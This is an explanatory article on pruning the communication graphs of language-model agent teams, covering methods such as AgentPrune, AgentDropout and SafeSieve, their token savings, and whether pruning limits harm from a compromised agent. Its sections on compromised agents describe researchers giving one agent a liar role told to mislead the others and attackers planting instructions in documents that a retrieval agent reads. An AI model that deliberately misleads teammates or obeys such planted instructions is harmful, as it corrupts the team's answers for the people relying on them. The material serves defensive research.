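# Pruning the communication graph of language-model agents as a defence against compromised agents

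## What is a communication graph of language-model agents, and how can one agent harm the others through it?

A team of language-model agents is a group of AI programs that work on one task and read one another's messages. The team's communication graph shows which agents read messages from which others. Because processing each message costs money, researchers have built methods that prune the graph by removing links or whole agents while trying to keep the answers as good as before. Some of these researchers also reported that pruned teams lost less accuracy than unpruned ones when one agent sent the others false information. If that holds generally, operators who prune to cut costs also get a security measure for free.

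### Agents, teams and rounds

A large language model takes text as input and writes text that continues it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses "agent" only for a model that runs in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through tools such as web search or a code interpreter, observes the outcome and plans again. Work on communication graphs uses the word more loosely. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which introduces the pruning method AgentPrune, describes an agent by four components: a base model, a role, a state that holds what the agent has gathered from earlier exchanges, and a set of tools. The role is a short passage of instructions in the model's input, telling it, for instance, to act as a mathematician or as a critic of the other agents' reasoning. Several agents can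 share one base model and differ only in their roles.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts a system as multi-agent when at least two separately addressable participants can affect one another's outputs. Asking one model the same question five times and keeping the most common answer does not qualify if a single participant runs the whole procedure.

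Teams work in rounds, and every agent writes one message per round. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard form of multi-agent debate. In round one, each agent answers the question alone. In each later round, it reads the answers its neighbours in the graph gave in the previous round, and criticises or revises its own. If the agents still disagree after the last round, a majority vote decides the answer. Instead of voting, other teams let one designated agent decide or take the output of whichever agent wrote last (*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025). The designated agent is often a summariser, which reads what the others wrote and composes the final answer. Debates tend to be short. Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds for mathematics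 and general knowledge questions and four for writing code.

### Links within a round and between rounds

In the communication graph, each agent is a node, and a directed link runs from one agent to another if the second reads the first's messages. Researchers usually store the graph as an adjacency matrix, a square table with a 1 for each link and a 0 elsewhere. Papers differ on whether the rows stand for senders, as in *MOC* (2026), or readers, as in *INFA-Guard* (2026).

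Zhang and colleagues divide the links into two kinds. A spatial link carries a message within one round, as when the critic reads the mathematician's message before writing its own. A temporal link carries a message from one round to the next. Many teams use both kinds, but the debate that Li and colleagues describe has only temporal links, and a team that passes its work once down a line has only spatial ones.

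Spatial links must form a directed acyclic graph, one in which no path along the links leads back to its starting point. If the critic needs the mathematician's message from this round and the mathematician needs the critic's, neither can begin, and a longer loop causes the same deadlock. Without loops, there is always an order in which each agent runs after all the agents it reads. Where the intended graph contains loops, Zhang and colleagues find a loop, delete one of its links at random, and repeat until none remains, so two runs of the same team can differ in the order in which agents write. Temporal links can form loops because the earlier round is already finished, so two agents can read each other's answers from it.

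Researchers disagree about whether forbidding loops in the graph is a drawback. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), which introduces the MacNet system, presents it as an advantage because information cannot flow backwards and designers need no special rules for breaking loops. *AnyMAC* (2025) objects that it rules out consulting the same agent twice. Without loops, an agent can mislead only the agents that run after it within a single round.

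### The usual shapes

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, and the last gives the answer. Zhang and colleagues cite MetaGPT, a software-writing system in which work passes from a product manager to an architect, then an engineer, then a tester. In a star, one central agent hands out instructions, collects the results and decides. A tree works the same way but has more levels of agents directing others. A layered graph resembles a small neural network. Each agent reads the output of every agent in the layer before, and the final layer has a single agent. In a complete graph, each agent reads the output of all those earlier in the running order, which gives the most connections possible without loops. No agent in a complete graph is obviously in charge, so Zhang and colleagues add a summariser that reads all the agents' output.

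Some graph shapes need more than one round. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private information leaks between agents, also tests a circle, which is a chain with its ends joined. A circle has no first agent, so at least one of its links has to be temporal, carrying messages from one round to the next.

If five agents, A to E, write in that order, a chain has 4 links. In the complete graph, each agent reads all the earlier ones, so B reads one agent, C two, D three and E four. That makes 10 links, or n(n−1)/2 for n agents. Full debate adds a temporal link from every agent to every other one, which is 5 × 4 = 20 more, so a complete graph with full debate has 30 links. Some versions also feed each agent its own last answer, which raises the number of temporal links to 25.

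The density of a graph is the share of possible links that are present. The chain has 4 of the 10 possible spatial links, so its density is 0.4.

### What the links cost

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. Zhang and colleagues estimate a team's consumption as

C = K × (c_S × L_S + c_T × L_T + c_q × n)

Here K is the number of rounds, n the number of agents, L_S and L_T the numbers of spatial and temporal links, c_S and c_T the average lengths of the messages those links carry, and c_q the length of the question. The formula counts what the agents read. The amount they write depends mostly on the number of agents, since each produces one message a round regardless of how many others read it.

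If each message has 200 tokens and the question has 100, the agents in the five-agent chain read 4 × 200 + 5 × 100 = 1,300 tokens per round. In the complete graph they read 2,500. Adding full debate raises the total to 6,500, five times that of the chain, though they read fewer tokens in the first round because there are no earlier messages. Ten agents in the same dense arrangement would have 45 spatial and 90 temporal links, four and a half times as many as five agents have.

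The measured savings follow the formula fairly well. Li and colleagues had six GPT-3.5 agents debate competition mathematics problems on progressively sparser graphs. Input tokens fell by 14.6% at a density of 4/5, by 29.2% at 3/5 and by 41.5% at 2/5. The saving is smaller than the share of links removed because part of the input, mainly the question, does not travel along links. Teams can also reduce token use without cutting links. In MacNet, agents pass on only the finished piece of work and leave out the discussion behind it. According to the calculation in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, the load on the last agent of a complete graph then grows in proportion to the size of the team instead of its square.

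### How one agent misleads the rest

Yang and colleagues distinguish four places an attacker can work from: outside the system, through content that the system reads; at the user's interface; inside the team, controlling one or more members; and in shared machinery such as the router that delivers messages. A compromised agent is a team member whose messages an attacker controls, or whose instructions the attacker has changed to mislead.

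The simplest way to compromise an agent is to rewrite its role prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave one randomly chosen agent the role of a liar, with instructions to give a wrong answer with a false analysis and to "try your best to mislead other agents". In a separate test, they replaced the agent's model with a program that emits incoherent text. This is more like a malfunction than a lie, and other agents should find it easier to ignore, though the team still loses a useful member.

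An attacker can also poison what an agent reads, without changing its role or model. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a team of six agents that analyses financial documents, including a retrieval agent that reads companies' filings with the US securities regulator. Anyone who can plant instructions in a filing can attack the team without touching its software. *PropGuard* (2026) also lists stored memories and the outputs of external tools as entry points. The attacker then needs no access to the links between agents, because the compromised agent relays the attack through its ordinary messages, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes.

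The honest agents do not know which agent is compromised. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) explicitly assumes this, and also assumes that agents cannot tell another agent's honest mistake from a deliberate falsehood. A pruning defence therefore has to decide which links to cut without that knowledge.

In this example, the attacker controls B in the team of five, and E gives the final answer. The table shows where B's message goes in one round. For the star and the tree, it counts only the links that carry results towards E. In the tree, A and B report to C, and C and D report to E. In the layered graph, A and B are in the first layer, and C and D are in the second.

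| Shape | Spatial links | Read B directly | Reached only second-hand | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | C | D, E | A |
| Star, E at the centre | 4 | E | none | A, C, D |
| Tree, E at the top | 4 | C | E | A, D |
| Layered | 6 | C, D | E | A |
| Complete | 10 | C, D, E | none | A |

Three of the shapes have the same number of links but expose different agents, so the link count alone does not determine which agents are at risk. Second-hand exposure is also weaker than it appears from the graph, because C writes its own message after reading B and may repeat the lie, correct it or leave it out. How often agents repeat a lie has to be measured. But relaying can instead strengthen a false claim. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) notes that agents forward, summarise and amplify messages and store them in shared memory, where a false claim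 can outlast the exchange that produced it.

Temporal links expose more agents to B's message. With full debate, no message can reach A in round one, but in round two A and all the other agents read B's message.

Fewer links do not necessarily mean less harm, because a link can carry either a falsehood or the evidence that refutes it. In the complete graph, B's lie can reach E directly, through C, through D, or through C and then D. But E also reads A, whose first-round message B cannot have influenced. In the chain, E reads only D, so if C and D have both accepted the lie, E has nothing to check it against.

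How the team settles on its answer matters as much. Under a majority vote, B cannot outvote four agents who agree on the right answer unless it persuades two of them. But if the team would have split three to two in favour of the right answer, with B among the three, compromising B reverses the result even if B persuades nobody. If a summariser decides instead, it reads B's claim directly and may or may not weigh it well. If the attacker controls the agent that gives the final answer, the links between agents hardly matter. In a five-agent chain, an attack on a randomly chosen agent has a one in five chance of hitting that one.

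### Clean accuracy and attack damage

Researchers mostly test these teams on questions with known answers. Clean accuracy is the share of these questions that a team answers correctly when no agent is compromised. Attack damage is clean accuracy minus the same graph's accuracy under attack, in percentage points. The numbers below are invented.

| Graph | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack damage |
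|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 84 | 78 | 6 |
| Pruned | 88 | 81 | 7 |
| Very sparse | 76 | 73 | 3 |

Under attack, the pruned team scored three points higher than the dense team, but pruning did not make the team more resistant. The pruned team lost more accuracy to the liar than the dense team did, and came out ahead only because it started four points higher. The very sparse team lost the least accuracy but gave the worst answers. The pruned graph is the better choice for an operator who expects attacks and wants correct answers. The last column shows whether removing links blocks lies.

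Part of the damage from an attack comes from the team losing an honest member, and would occur even if nobody read that member's messages. The rest comes from other agents believing the lie. Yang and colleagues recommend separating such effects by removing the relation in question and running the system again. Suppose the dense team settles its answers by vote, and someone cuts all of B's outgoing links but still counts its vote. If accuracy under attack then rises from 78 to 82, four of the six points lost to the attack came through B's links and two came from its vote. Cutting links could recover at most those four points. Recovering the other two would require removing B from the team or discounting its vote.

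Damage is also the difference between two measurements, each with its own error. In the mathematics test by Li and colleagues, on 100 questions with all agents honest, accuracy varied by 1.4 to 2.3 points either way, depending on the graph. In a test of that size, a one-point gap like the one here between the dense and pruned teams could easily be chance.

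## How does one-shot pruning decide which links to cut, and what does it save?

Pruning methods start from the observation that debating agents often answer just as well when they read fewer of one another's messages. In the six-agent debates by Li and colleagues, the sparsest graph was a ring, in which each agent reads only its two neighbours. On competition mathematics problems, full debate got 64.0% right and the ring 66.0%, while two graphs of intermediate density scored 67.5% and 63.0%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, full debate and the ring both scored 84.5%, and the ring used 43.6% fewer input tokens. When GPT-4o agents answered questions about images, the ring scored 59.4% against 58.2% for full debate and used a third fewer tokens.

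Accuracy does not rise or fall steadily with graph density in these results, and many of the differences are about as large as the error ranges. The results are good evidence that removing links did not reduce accuracy on these tasks, but only weak evidence that it improved accuracy.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations for why sparse graphs work. First, they showed a single agent two to five answers from supposed teammates and varied how many were right. Seeing more answers helped when most were right, but misled the agent more often when most were wrong. This test used only three questions, with 100 runs each. Second, they found that sparse teams take longer to agree. Agents rarely change their minds once they all hold the same answer, so a team that agrees late has more rounds in which debate can correct a mistake. They concede that they have no theory of why sparse graphs work and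 no method for finding the best one.

### What counts as a redundant link

AgentPrune, a method from Zhang and colleagues, uses the agent team's own results to learn which links to remove. Before building it, they had four agents based on gpt-3.5-turbo answer MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and deleted links between the agents at random. They tested a complete graph of spatial links and full debate over temporal links. Removing 10% to 30% of the links raised accuracy by up to 2.83%. A complete graph of four agents has only six spatial links, so in that case the test removed just one or two.

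They call the unneeded links communication redundancy. Let G be a team's communication graph and φ(G) a measure of how good its solutions are, such as accuracy. The graph contains redundancy if it has a subgraph G_sub, with the same agents and a subset of the links, for which

φ(G_sub) ≥ φ(G)

The redundant links are those in G but not in G_sub. Taken literally, the condition holds for every team because any graph is a subgraph of itself, so it is informative only when G_sub has fewer links than G. A graph can also have several such subgraphs, and a link may be redundant relative to one and necessary in another. AgentPrune searches for a subgraph that drops as many links as possible while keeping φ within a small margin of its original value.

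φ measures the quality of the answers on whatever runs the researcher happens to use. If every agent in those runs is honest, a link that matters only when somebody lies will look redundant.

### From links to scores

AgentPrune begins with the two adjacency matrices of an existing team, one for spatial links and one for temporal links. It gives each a mask, a matrix of the same size that holds one score per link, initially 0.5. Multiplying the adjacency matrix by the mask, entry by entry, gives every existing link its score and leaves a zero wherever there was no link, so the method can remove links but not add them.

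AgentPrune treats each link's score as the probability of including that link in a trial graph. For each training question, it draws ten graphs at random using these probabilities, removes any loops among the spatial links, and marks the team's answer on each graph. It marks multiple-choice and mathematics answers by whether they are correct, and code by whether it passes its tests.

The next step is to raise the scores of links that were present when the team succeeded. The usual way to improve a set of numbers is to compute how the result changes as each number changes, but a team's mark passes through language models and sometimes a compiler, and nobody can differentiate through those. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning that needs only the marks and the probabilities of the trials. If s is the score of a link and M the number of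 graphs drawn, their equations give the update direction as

(1/M) × (sum of the marks of the sampled graphs that contain the link) / s

One-shot pruning calculates the probability of a sampled graph as the product of its links' scores. The printed equation omits the factor of 1 − s that a full probability would include for each link left out, where s is that link's score. As printed, the marks can only raise a link's score, so a link falls behind when other links' scores rise faster.

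After this short learning phase, AgentPrune ranks the links by score and deletes the lowest-scoring fraction p, separately for spatial and temporal links. In the paper, p is 30% or 50%. The remaining graph then stays fixed, which is why the pruning is called one-shot. The spatial links can still form loops, which the agent team has to break on every run.

AgentPrune's released code works differently. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which runs that code, describes pruning during training. Every few iterations, the program permanently drops a fixed share of the remaining links, those with the lowest scores, and continues training the rest. A link dropped for scoring badly in the first few iterations has no chance to recover. Comparing results for "AgentPrune" therefore requires knowing which of the two procedures produced them.

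### A mask worked by hand

Suppose four agents, A to D, write in that order on a complete graph with six spatial links. All scores are 0.5, and to keep the example short, the method draws four graphs instead of ten.

| Sampled graph | Links present | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A→B, A→D, C→D | right |
| 2 | A→C, B→C, B→D | wrong |
| 3 | A→B, B→D, C→D | right |
| 4 | A→D, B→C, C→D | right |

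Link C→D appears in three graphs that led to a right answer. Its update is (1/4) × 3 / 0.5 = 1.5. With a step size of 0.1, its score rises from 0.5 to 0.65. The next table shows the results of the same calculation for every link. A pruning ratio of 50% keeps the top three.

| Link | Right answers with the link present | Update | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C→D | 3 | 1.5 | 0.65 | kept |
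| A→B | 2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | kept |
| A→D | 2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | kept |
| B→C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | cut |
| B→D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | cut |
| A→C | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | cut |

In the pruned graph, B reads A's message, but no agent reads B's within the round. AgentPrune removes links and never whole agents, so B still runs and the operator still pays for it. That money is wasted unless a temporal link passes on B's message or a summariser reads it.

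There is also little evidence for the cut. A→C was removed because it appeared in only one graph, and the team happened to answer incorrectly with that graph. A real run draws ten graphs for each of 5 to 20 questions, for a total of 50 to 200 trials.

### The low-rank term

The example leaves out that AgentPrune, besides rewarding success, pushes the masks towards low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that carry independent information, so a row that is a multiple of another adds nothing. In a low-rank mask, agents resemble one another in whom they send to and whom they read. Zhang and colleagues say that this helps to remove redundant, noisy and even malicious messages, and they cite earlier work on attacks against graphs. Their experiments do not isolate that effect under attack.

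Finding the matrix of lowest rank is computationally intractable, so the method instead minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. These values measure how strongly the matrix acts along each independent direction. A second condition keeps the mask close to the original adjacency matrix, because otherwise setting every score to zero would minimise the norm.

This term is called "low-rank sparsity", but low rank and few links are different properties. If five agents are in full debate and each also reads its own last answer, the temporal matrix has 25 ones, and its rank is 1 because all its rows are the same. If each agent reads only its own last answer, the matrix has five ones and a rank of 5. The nuclear norm is 5 in both cases, so the term alone does not favour the graph with fewer links. The links are removed by the cut at ratio p.

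With the term switched off, clean accuracy was about 0.4 points lower on average across six benchmarks, whether the team started from a complete graph or a random one. The largest drop was 1.07 points, and accuracy rose slightly in one of the twelve comparisons. Differences of this size could be noise, since the tables give no error ranges.

### Two ways to train the mask

In the dialogue-level mode, the team talks for one or two rounds of a single long task while AgentPrune learns the mask. AgentPrune then cuts the graph, and the team finishes the task using the remaining links. Zhang and colleagues suggest this mode for jobs that take more than five rounds, such as writing a whole code repository. However, learning the mask requires a score for the task before the team has finished it. A test suite could supply that score for code, but it is hard to see what would for an open-ended report.

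In the question-level mode, the team learns the mask on the first 5, 10 or 20 questions and answers the rest on the pruned graph. This suits benchmarks, which typically use two rounds per question. It requires known answers to the first questions and relies on later questions being similar.

The mask seems to carry over between similar tasks. A graph learned on GSM8K scored 80.5% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, compared with 79.5% for a graph learned on AQuA itself. A graph learned on SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, scored slightly lower than the unpruned complete graph on AQuA and on another arithmetic set. All these differences are about one percentage point or less.

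### When the learning phase pays for itself

Learning costs money, because the team answers each training question M times instead of once. Zhang and colleagues work out the balance for the question-level mode. Let Q be the total number of questions, Q′ the number used for learning, K the number of rounds, and p the share of links cut. Write L for the tokens that all the links carry in one round of the unpruned graph, and W for the tokens the agents spend reading the question in one round. The unpruned team consumes

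Q × K × (L + W)

The pruned team consumes, during learning and afterwards,

M × Q′ × K × (L + W) + (Q − Q′) × K × ((1 − p) × L + W)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the saving:

K × L × [pQ + (1 − p − M) × Q′] − K × W × (M − 1) × Q′

The bracket largely determines the saving, since links usually carry far more tokens than the question. Its first term grows with the number of questions, and its second is a fixed deduction for learning. With p = 0.5, M = 10 and Q′ = 10, the bracket equals 0.5Q − 95. At 100 questions that is −45, so pruning uses more tokens than it saves. At 1,000 questions it is 405, so pruning saves 40.5% of the tokens that the links would have carried.

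Ignoring the small W term, the saving turns positive when Q exceeds Q′ × (M − 1 + p) / p. With M = 10, the break-even number of questions is:

| Questions used for learning | Cutting 30% of links | Cutting 50% of links |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 155 | 95 |
| 10 | 310 | 190 |
| 20 | 620 | 380 |

The team of five from the opening section has a complete graph and uses full debate. In each round, its agents together read 6,000 tokens of one another's messages and 500 tokens of question text. Compared with no pruning, cutting half the links after learning on ten questions would reduce the team's reading by 37% over 1,000 questions but increase it by 48% over 100. However many questions the team answered, the saving could not pass 46%, because the agents would still read the question and the messages on the remaining links.

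The formula overstates the break-even point in one way and understates it in another. It assumes every learning run uses the full graph, though a graph drawn with scores of 0.5 contains only about half the links. Correcting for this lowers the break-even point from 190 questions to about 90. But the formula counts only what the agents read. With ten runs per question, they also write ten times as much during the learning phase. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, and cutting links does not recover that cost.

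On large benchmarks, the learning phase uses a small share of the input tokens. On GSM8K, which has about 8,500 questions, it took between 2.6% and 4.2% of all input tokens in the four teams with reported figures.

### Measured savings

Zhang and colleagues added AgentPrune to two existing frameworks and tested it with gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 models released in 2023. AutoGen organises agents in conversations. In these tests, a manager directs an engineer, a critic, a code executor and a stand-in for the user. GPTSwarm itself tunes the links among agents. The table shows the results for teams of five GPT-4 agents, with the reductions calculated from the reported token counts. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

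| Framework and test | Input tokens before | Input tokens after | Reduction | Cost before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, MMLU | 486,034 | 349,583 | 28% | $7.54, $6.09 | 82.13, 82.78 |
| AutoGen, HumanEval | 492,273 | 315,105 | 36% | $8.83, $7.34 | 85.41, 86.65 |
| AutoGen, GSM8K | 4,327,740 | 3,791,251 | 12% | $73.21, $59.60 | 90.06, 92.85 |
| GPTSwarm, MMLU | 3,055,230 | 990,312 | 68% | $47.60, $23.05 | 83.98, 83.05 |
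| GPTSwarm, HumanEval | 2,736,136 | 745,617 | 73% | $57.49, $29.80 | 88.49, 88.96 |
| GPTSwarm, GSM8K | 14,005,945 | 3,526,035 | 75% | $234.76, $57.17 | 89.74, 90.58 |

The paper summarises these results as a token reduction of 28.1% to 72.8%, but its percentages for GSM8K do not match its own token counts. It states that 59.9% of the input tokens remained with AutoGen and 39.4% with GPTSwarm, while the counts give 87.6% and 25.2%. Based on the counts, the reduction ranges from 12% to 75%.

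In eleven of the twelve runs, the reported dollar cost is within five cents of what the token counts would cost at $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The exception is pruned AutoGen on GSM8K, where the token counts come to $72.62 but the reported cost is $59.60. One of these numbers must be wrong. If the counts are right, pruning saved less than a dollar out of $73.

With AutoGen, the cost fell by less than 20% in every case, even where input tokens fell by a third. This is because output tokens cost three times as much as input tokens, and the agents produced about as many of them as before or slightly more.

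With GPTSwarm, output also fell, from 3.2 million tokens to 0.7 million on GSM8K. Cutting links cannot easily explain this drop, because all five agents still write. GPTSwarm uses many tokens to tune its own graph, which is the paper's explanation for its higher token use, so part of the saving probably comes from replacing that tuning procedure with one that uses fewer tokens.

The same caution applies to the best-known comparison, in which AgentPrune matched the accuracy of leading designs on MMLU for $5.6 against $43.7. The higher figure is for GPTSwarm, which the appendix lists at $43.56. The $5.6 is for a different, simpler team, since GPTSwarm cost $23.05 even after pruning. Before any pruning, GPTSwarm and DyLAN, another tuned design, used 2.4 to 5.3 times as many input tokens as a plain random graph. Much of the gap in cost therefore comes from the difference between simple and elaborate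 teams.

Pruning saves little when the graph is already sparse. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports on a pruning method for graphs made by G-Designer, which generates a graph to suit each task. With a budget that removes half the links, total token use across six benchmarks fell by only 2.2%, from 19.0 million to 18.6 million, and average accuracy barely changed. Savings were largest on the programming tasks, at 11.5%. Operators can expect to save far more by pruning a full debate than a chain or a tree, and Zhang and colleagues exclude chains as too simple to prune.

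### Does it matter which links go?

A pruned team may keep its accuracy because the method preserved the links that matter, or because the team had so many spare links that almost any selection would do. The difference matters for security because a method that cannot identify useful links when every agent is honest has little chance of identifying harmful ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared learned with random pruning of half the links, using five GPT-4 agents on six benchmarks and three starting graphs. The learned mask did better in 17 of the 18 comparisons, sometimes by wide margins. On the complete graph, random pruning lowered SVAMP accuracy from 89.5% to 83.9%, while AgentPrune raised it to 91.9%. The random pruning results also qualify the finding that motivated the method, because losing one or two links in six may help a team of weaker models, but losing half at random usually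 hurt this team of stronger ones.

The structure of the pruned graphs gives some further support. On MMLU, a team with a critic and a knowledge expert ended up with many links into the critic and many out of the expert, which suits their roles. This evidence comes from individual graphs, so it is an illustration more than a test.

The gains over the unpruned graph are harder to interpret. AgentPrune on a complete graph averaged 89.7% over the six benchmarks, against 86.6% for the complete graph alone. But the unpruned graph had no temporal links, while AgentPrune started with a full set of them, so the three-point gain combines the effects of adding temporal links and pruning. The GSM8K score for the unpruned complete graph is also inconsistent, at 86.49% in the main results and 93.80% in the table on transfer between tasks. AgentPrune gained 9.1 points over the first figure but only 1.8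 over the second. In the AutoGen and GPTSwarm runs, which compare the same framework with and without pruning, scores changed by between −0.9 and +2.8 points.

A rough calculation suggests why the mask might choose badly. Suppose the learning phase uses ten questions with ten sampled graphs each, so that each link appears in about 50 of the 100 trials. Suppose also that the team answers correctly 90% of the time with one useful link and 80% without it, while another link makes no difference. The published update rule depends on how many successful trials included each link, which averages 45 for the useful link and 42.5 for the useless one. Chance alone shifts each count by about five either way, so the useless link would have the higher count about one time in three. Stronger models make this worse, because when a team succeeds on nearly every trial, the successes provide little information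 about any particular link.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, had eight agents based on GPT-4o-mini debate for 14 rounds, with each agent reading two others per round. They compared a fixed ring, two peers drawn at random in every round, and two peers chosen by an adaptation of AgentPrune's learned scores for temporal links. Every agent read the same number of messages in all three set-ups, so only the choice of links differed.

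| Choice of peers | Average accuracy on five benchmarks | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring | 76.27% | 57,250 |
| Two random peers each round | 76.87% | 57,380 |
| Learned, in the style of AgentPrune | 76.27% | 57,590 |
| Two random peers, stopping after round three | 77.33% | 12,360 |

The learned choice led on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, by about a point, with an error range of more than four points. It showed no consistent advantage over random choice, and it needed calibration questions that random choice does not. The test used an adaptation of AgentPrune with only temporal links and eight agents sharing one model. In AgentPrune's original tests, the agents had different roles, and messages from a critic and a mathematician may well differ in value in a way that messages from eight copies of one model do not. The result does not contradict the random-pruning comparison above,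 but it suggests that the wide margins there are specific to the set-up.

In the last row of the table, stopping the debate after round three saved much more, cutting token use by 78% with no loss in average accuracy. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and the short debate used the fewest tokens every time. It usually kept its accuracy, though GPT-4.1 lost almost five points on GSM8K. This fits poorly with the suggestion by Li and colleagues that sparse teams do well because they debate for longer. AgentPrune's own mathematics and general knowledge tests ran for only two rounds, so stopping early could have saved little there.

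## How do later methods learn which links or agents to remove?

With AgentPrune, the operator still pays to run agents whose output no other agent reads, and the graph is the same for every question. Some later methods remove whole agents. Others build a new graph for each question or change the links while the team is working. Most still learn from the team's correct answers, but several also use other evidence, such as the agents' role descriptions or how much two agents disagree.

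### Removing whole agents

The 2025 method AgentDropout removes agents as well as links. *SafeSieve* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as extending AgentPrune's mask from links to agents, with task results guiding further cuts across the rounds. An agent can take part in one round and be left out of another.

Removing an agent saves the tokens it would write as well as those it would read, whereas cutting links only reduces what agents read. In the five-agent team from the opening section, with a complete graph and full debate, the agents read 6,500 tokens per round and write about 1,000. If output tokens cost three times as much as input tokens, a round costs as much as 9,500 input tokens. Cutting half the 30 links lowers that to 6,500, and removing one agent along with its 12 links lowers it by about as much, to 6,400.

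Removing an agent also removes its vote, so this kind of pruning could recover the accuracy a team loses to a lying agent's vote, if the method removes the right agent.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who developed a competing method, found AgentDropout slightly less accurate than AgentPrune. It averaged 92.62% against 92.78% on six benchmarks with DeepSeek-V3 agents, and 86.40% against 87.28% with GPT-4o-mini agents. In a team that mixed five models of different prices, AgentDropout used 7% fewer tokens than AgentPrune. It cost 11% less because most of the token savings were on the two most expensive models.

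### Choosing a team for each question

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication*, choose both the agents and the links anew for each question. They want the graph A that, for a question Q, maximises

U(A | Q) − λ × C(A)

U is the team's success on the task, such as its accuracy. C is the number of tokens the agents send one another, and λ sets how much accuracy the operator will give up to save tokens. Suppose a team with a dense graph answers 91% of questions correctly using 10,000 tokens per question, and one with a sparse graph answers 89% correctly using 4,000. If λ is half a percentage point per thousand tokens, the dense graph scores 91 − 5 = 86 and the sparse one 89 − 2 = 87. If λ is a fifth of a point, the dense graph scores higher, at 89 against 88.2.

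The training procedure never calculates this quantity. In the first stage, a program samples teams of different sizes from a fixed pool of agents, typically 2,000 in all. It tunes each team's links on a task and keeps the two most accurate teams per task. The selection does not depend on token use, so the program would keep the dense graph in the example whatever the value of λ. This produces 460 example graphs: 200 for general reasoning, 100 for mathematics and 160 for code.

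In the second stage, a graph neural network, which describes each node using information from the nodes it connects to, learns to reproduce these examples. It takes the agents' profiles and the question as input, and produces a weight between 0 and 1 for every link and a score for every agent. Agents that score below 0.5 are removed. The training penalises departures from the example graphs and adds a small penalty for each agent that stays. Only this second penalty directly favours teams that use less compute, and it is based on the number of agents instead of the number of tokens.

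With GPT-4o-mini agents, the method averaged 91.04% on six benchmarks, compared with 89.56% for G-Designer. On HumanEval it scored 90.62%, below the 92.85% of MaAS, a method that searches over many team designs. Choosing agents and weighting links both seem to contribute. Removing the choice of agents lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 3.5 points on three benchmarks and made prompts 22% to 30% longer. Removing the link weights lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 5.0 points.

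Li, Zhao and colleagues report cutting token use by more than 90%, but that figure comes from a comparison on MMLU with GPTSwarm, which uses an especially large number of tokens. Against GPTSwarm, the cut was 65% on GSM8K and 22% on HumanEval. Against G-Designer, it was about 13% on GSM8K, from 5.5 million tokens to 4.8 million. These figures count prompt tokens per query, so they exclude the computation needed to sample and tune the example teams.

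Smaller teams probably explain little of the MMLU saving. In a separate analysis with a pool of nine agents, the graphs clustered around eight agents for general reasoning and 3.6 for mathematics and code. The method sometimes keeps agents that a human designer would discard. For one question about society and the economy, it chose a statistician, a programmer and a doctor, who did better than any team the researchers picked by hand.

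*RADAR* (ICML 2026) also produces a graph for each question, but builds it in steps using diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. A network learns to undo random changes to good examples, then creates new ones by starting from noise and removing it a little at a time. RADAR uses the effective size of the graph to guide these steps.

In social network analysis, a person's effective size is the number of their contacts minus a deduction for ties among those contacts. An agent that exchanges messages with four others who never talk to each other has an effective size of 4. If all four also talk to each other, they probably pass on much the same information, and the six ties among them reduce the effective size to 4 − (2 × 6)/4 = 1. RADAR presumably uses a version of this measure, since its stated aim is to reduce redundant communication. Its developers report higher accuracy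 and lower token use than recent methods on six benchmarks.

### SafeSieve: from role descriptions to results

AgentPrune knows nothing about a link until the team has answered some questions. SafeSieve, which the AAAI conference published in its proceedings in March 2026, gives every link a score before the team starts. The score combines two numbers. The first is the similarity between the two agents' role embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the role descriptions. The second is an expert language model's rating of how well the two roles work together, rounded to one of five levels:

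starting score = γ × similarity + (1 − γ) × expert rating

Similarity alone would favour links between near-identical agents, such as two mathematicians with the same instructions, which may add little to each other's work. The expert rating is meant to correct for that, and γ sets the balance between similarity and the rating.

Once the team is working, each link also earns a history score:

history score = correct answers credited to this link / correct answers credited to all active links

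The denominator contains a small extra constant to prevent division by zero. At step t of a run with T steps, the full score is

(1 − t/T) × α × starting score + [β₀ + (β₁ − β₀) × t/T] × history score

Here α is the initial weight of the starting score, and β₀ and β₁ are the lowest and highest weights of the history score. By the last step, only the history score counts.

The next table shows this for two links in an invented 20-link team. It uses α = 1, β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 5, and keeps the history scores constant to simplify the calculation.

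| Link | Starting score | History score | Full score at the start | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic → programmer | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.425 | 0.15 |
| Tester → programmer | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

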